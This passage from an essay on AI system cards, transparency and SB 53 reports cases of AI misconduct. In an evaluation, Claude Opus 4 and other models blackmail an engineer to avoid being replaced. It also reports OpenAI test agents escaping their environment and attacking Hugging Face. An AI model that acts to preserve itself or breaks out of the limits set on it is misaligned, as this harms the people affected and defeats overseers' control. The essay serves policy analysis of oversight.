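A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word can work better. In the same example, any penalty above 5 makes aggression unprofitable. But the gain from overwhelming power might be far larger than 5, and a state with such power might no longer care about its reputation abroad. Its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. New leaders could take power, or the current ones could change their minds once domination looked possible. Patell and Guest see more promise in material costs that a state would recover only by keeping its word, such as assets in escrow, though these have little precedent and would have to be very large.

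A system card does badly by this standard. Red teaming is mostly a sunk cost, and an aggressive government also wants weapons that work and do not misfire. But cards may not need to meet such a strict standard. Patell and Guest point out that real adversaries would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the United States wanted to exploit one, so modest reassurance might keep them from attacking. The 2023 proposal also dealt mainly with accidents and misreadings, which both sides want to avoid.

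To be reassured, a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that no other powerful systems exist. Cards address only the first claim, and their evidence for it is limited because a model's owner can, for little money, undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. Checking the second claim might require outsiders to look for secret data centers by tracking large amounts of computing power.

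### One model, civilian and military uses

Even an accurate card for a known model doesn't tell a rival how the owner will use the model. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he was at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines how easily other states can tell a foundation model's civilian uses from its military ones, which he calls distinguishability. He takes the term from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who pair it with integration, or how widely and deeply a technology has spread through civilian and military life. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and foundation models tend to have both.

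Hickey finds ambiguity at four points. The first is a model's inputs. The computers that model the climate can also simulate a military campaign, although he thinks computing power is still the easiest input to monitor. The second is the model's capabilities, since a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. The third is the system developers build with the model. An army could use a customer-service chatbot for psychological operations, for example. The fourth is deployment, where the ambiguity depends largely on who may use the system, which partners the company chooses and how long a military conversion would take. A slow and expensive conversion gives rivals more time to notice it.

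A foundation model is easy to repurpose, so a rival has much less reason to believe a card's statement that the model is for civilian use than to believe the smile detector's list of intended uses. The parts of a system card that cover access rules and monitoring are more useful because they concern actual deployment, but the owner can rewrite those rules.

More intrusive checks revive the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state must reveal more to prove compliance when a technology's uses are harder to distinguish, and inspectors are more likely to see other secrets when the technology is more integrated. The paper still expects states to accept a fairly high risk of exposure for a treaty on superintelligence, because the benefit would be so large. A state that only publishes a card gets no such concession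 from its rivals.

Hickey draws his remedies from the US-Soviet treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. They include better information-sharing, red lines for military competition and limits on specific weapon platforms. Limits on platforms avoid some of the problem because a rival can count missile launchers, much as spies once counted warships.

### Giving outsiders something to check

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2023 proceedings, thinks the problem is hard but may be solvable. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the November 2024 US election, he writes that outsiders would need high confidence that a developer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one or let its technology be stolen. They would also need high confidence that its statements about risks, safeguards and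 uses are complete and accurate, that it has no current plan to harm others, and that any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to respond.

A card could supply many of the statements, but readers would still need evidence that the statements were accurate and that nothing important was missing, which is even harder to show. Brundage judged that no pre-release testing in the AI industry had come close to his standard.

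He proposes ways to check claims without exposing everything behind them. A neutral auditor could confirm a claim and keep the evidence confidential. Regulators could require all companies to disclose the same information, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for going first. States or companies could also exchange information in small steps, each waiting for the other to reciprocate.

Technical tools could do some of the auditor's work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of checking a claim that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset. If rivals developed such tools together, each would have more reason to trust the results. Some methods could also reveal properties of a model that its own developers did not know about, which could help a rival improve its own technology.

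Brundage also wanted an international system of rewards for whistleblowers, such as an employee who reveals that a laboratory deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. Even a thorough audit could miss this. Ideally, the prospect of exposure would deter most deception, so the system would pay few rewards. He warned that it would need careful design, because rewards could also encourage people to leak dangerous technology or fabricate reports, and whistleblowers in military programs could be in great danger.

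Brundage pointed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions, as a precedent. He suggested similar trials for AI, beginning with companies, and thought that militaries might eventually test one another's systems. Software is harder to inspect than an explosion, but he noted that AI depends on physical chips that governments can track. He also accepted that some militaries might not want to look harmless, since a frightening reputation helps deter attack.

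### What governments were willing to share

In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from a diverse group of states to consider ten proposals, some with more than one option, and to score each option from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Ioana Puscas (2024) reports the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*. None of the ten was a model card or system card. The closest was voluntary publication of good practices and lessons from AI testing, which scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. This proposal resembles the 2023 workshop's suggestion that governments publish their procedures.

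Delegates found a public commitment to write a national AI strategy the most acceptable option (3.7), and it would require a state to reveal very little. They preferred funding training for the people who review the legality of AI weapons (3.3) to publishing even general information about how they conduct those reviews (3.0). A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI came last (2.5). These averages cover only the states that attended, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. She regards existing national strategies for military AI as, in effect, early confidence-building measures, but adds that they do not by themselves build trust between adversaries.

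Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already have something like a card, a form for reporting relevant activities to one another every year. Few states have submitted the forms consistently. Some lack trained staff, but Puscas considers unwillingness the bigger and more persistent obstacle. Some entries conflict with public information about a country's laboratories, and a state may report no major changes despite rapid growth in its biotech industry. Honest officials also make mistakes when they are short of time or when agencies fail to coordinate, and a rival may struggle to tell these mistakes from lies.

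Nuclear reporting gives more grounds for hope. Other governments have reacted sternly when states abruptly stopped long-standing voluntary reports on their nuclear activities. A first report may be easy for a state to make, but stopping after decades of reporting harms the state politically.

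## What developers disclosed, and what the law added, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have published cards for only a few years, and until 2026 mostly by choice. Several groups of researchers have counted what developers left out.

### Thirty-two thousand cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the widest count, and it covers ordinary models, most of them far less powerful than GPT-4. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, 32,111 had a card, and these accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that mark the usual sections. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. This method shows whether a section exists, but not whether its contents are true or useful.

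| Section | Share of all cards that have it | Share among the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model but left out how well it worked and where it failed, which the 2019 template was mainly meant to record. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set instead of results by group. Environmental sections were rare, and model-building tools had generated about 85 percent of them automatically, so a filled-in section is weak evidence that anyone thought about the subject.

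Better cards would not have taken long to write. A Hugging Face employee took an average of 40 minutes each to write detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for this kind of commercial reward.

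### Scoring the large companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest record of what the companies that build the most powerful models disclose. Its researchers score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses its main sources of training data, the hardware it used and any risk tests by outsiders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three editions.

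| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

The average score fell in 2025, but it is not directly comparable with the 2024 average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without them, the average would have been about 49. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to method, because companies could publish new facts in the reports they sent to the researchers.

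However, changes to the indicators cannot explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent.

IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models would give a foreign government more reason to worry, were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Unraveling seems to have stalled among them, either because customers do not take silence as a bad sign or because the companies value their secrets more than a better reputation.

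Companies tended to publish their tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model may score well simply because its training data included the answers, and readers cannot correct for this without knowing the extent of the overlap.

### Missing and late cards

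In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. It published a card in mid-April, after the public had been using the model for weeks. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

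OpenAI's reason was the better of the two, because a model that adds little to its predecessors' capabilities may not need another long report. Calling a model experimental does not protect the people already using it. But both companies relied on labels they applied themselves, so outsiders could not tell whether a missing card meant the model was unremarkable, the tests were late or the results were embarrassing.

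### Headlines about blackmail

Anthropic's experience a month later showed why a developer might prefer to disclose less. The 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another model and that the engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and made the threat in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the replacement shared Claude's values.

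Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options. TechCrunch nevertheless reported in its headline that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, without indicating that the engineers were fictional. In June, Anthropic published a similar experiment on models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1, the model without a card, did so in 80 percent. Someone who had read only the May headlines would have thought this common problem was unique to Anthropic, the company that disclosed it.

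Despite the bad press, Anthropic published an even longer card for Claude Mythos Preview the following year. A more cautious company or a defense ministry might respond by disclosing less. If readers punish developers more for disclosing a failure than for publishing no report, developers benefit from running fewer tests or publishing fewer results, and the remaining cards become less informative.

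### Agents and long documents

By 2025 developers were also selling agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a terminal. The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed 30 agents and found that only four had their own system cards. The underlying model's card is a poor substitute because the risk also depends on which permissions the agent's developer decides to offer. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with permission to run commands on a company's servers.

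Published cards have moved away from the documents that participants in the 2023 workshop wanted, which policymakers would be able to read. The average Hugging Face card had 191 words, and the 2019 proposal allowed one or two pages, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70. It opens with a safety overview of about two pages that a diplomat could read, but later sections have technical headings such as "CoT Controllability" and "Metagaming in Training". Much of the length comes from evidence that an expert would want, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organization. Including that evidence makes the card so long that most readers have to rely on the developer's own summary.

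### California's law

California's SB 53 made some of this disclosure compulsory in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53, its successor, as much narrower and "very light-touch". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, in which lawmakers noted that not all developers had reported consistently or sufficiently under the voluntary system.

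The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the company must provide | Which companies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | The public |
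| In the same report, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk, with yearly reviews and an explanation of any material change within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
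| A report on any critical safety incident within 15 days | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |

A system card or model card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. That information includes intended uses, which were also in the 2019 template, but not the template's error rates for different groups. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

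Large developers must also follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. All frontier developers face a similar ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules turn some of a card's claims into costly signals, because a large developer that lies now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Someone also has to discover the lie, and the law helps by protecting employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations, although it does not offer them the rewards that Brundage had proposed.

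The gaps in the disclosures SB 53 requires are larger for a foreign government. Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or national security, though they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A rival could not learn from these documents how the American military might use a model.

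### Promises that a company writes for itself

The first public dispute began within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the nonprofit Midas Project argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that only models that could also work independently for long periods needed the safeguards. It had given this interpretation in the model's system card, so it used the same document to explain its rules and to show that it had followed them. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of a model's independence and relied on indirect measures.

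In May OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of rising capability for every category except manipulation, for which it describes its methods as exploratory. In the top tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control.

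In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, because the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The cards instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, under which the company had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

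In the new framework, OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute, which requires a summary of the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary, and if it made no assessment, it may not have followed its framework.

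But a summary need not contain a tier. The Astra card has more than 25 pages on whether monitors can catch the model misbehaving, which is part of what distinguishes the loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI could argue that these pages are enough, but they don't give readers a simple way to compare the company's conduct with its promise, as the tiers would have. The omission therefore matters for trust even if a court found it legal.

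California then sued OpenAI over a different failure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about the incident. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the lawsuit, filed on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

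The agents in the July attack ran on experimental models. The state says OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed these models' safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and reports on internal use go to the state in confidence. The public would therefore not have found these models' risks in a card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day after the lawsuit, does have a section on internal deployment. It still assesses the models under the Preparedness Framework, whose categories include AI that can improve itself, part of what the newer framework calls loss of control.

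### Bringing in outsiders

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) expanded Brundage's earlier idea of a neutral auditor. It proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. Auditors would interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training and the developer's records of safety decisions. They would also audit models that the developer uses internally, and their findings would expire when the system changed too much.

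This would address a card's main weakness, which is that its author also chooses the evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Outside testing alone does not solve this, because developers can heavily influence when testers work, what they examine and what they publish. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees may also be reluctant to offend it, so the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

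The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. A hostile government would probably want the fourth, because only at that level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. That government would also have to trust the auditors, who may be citizens of the country it fears.

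In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a less demanding reform, "audit cards", which would make existing tests easier to judge. They had found that most evaluation reports left out facts such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. An audit card would state who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods and resources they used, how they protected the process from interference and who reviewed the work. A reader could then tell whether the auditors had spent a week questioning the model through a public chat window or a month working with the base model. But audit cards still depend on honest reporting, and they don't give auditors any access that the developer has refused.

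*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, examines the government's role in checking developers. Under a trust-but-verify approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Several contributors to the paper have since moved to organizations with a stake in how developers are checked, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

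Unlike a volunteer auditor, a government can compel answers and punish lies, but California has so far relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. The Carnegie report concludes that the state still needs stronger means of evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form, so a foreign analyst will not be able to match an incident to a developer's card.
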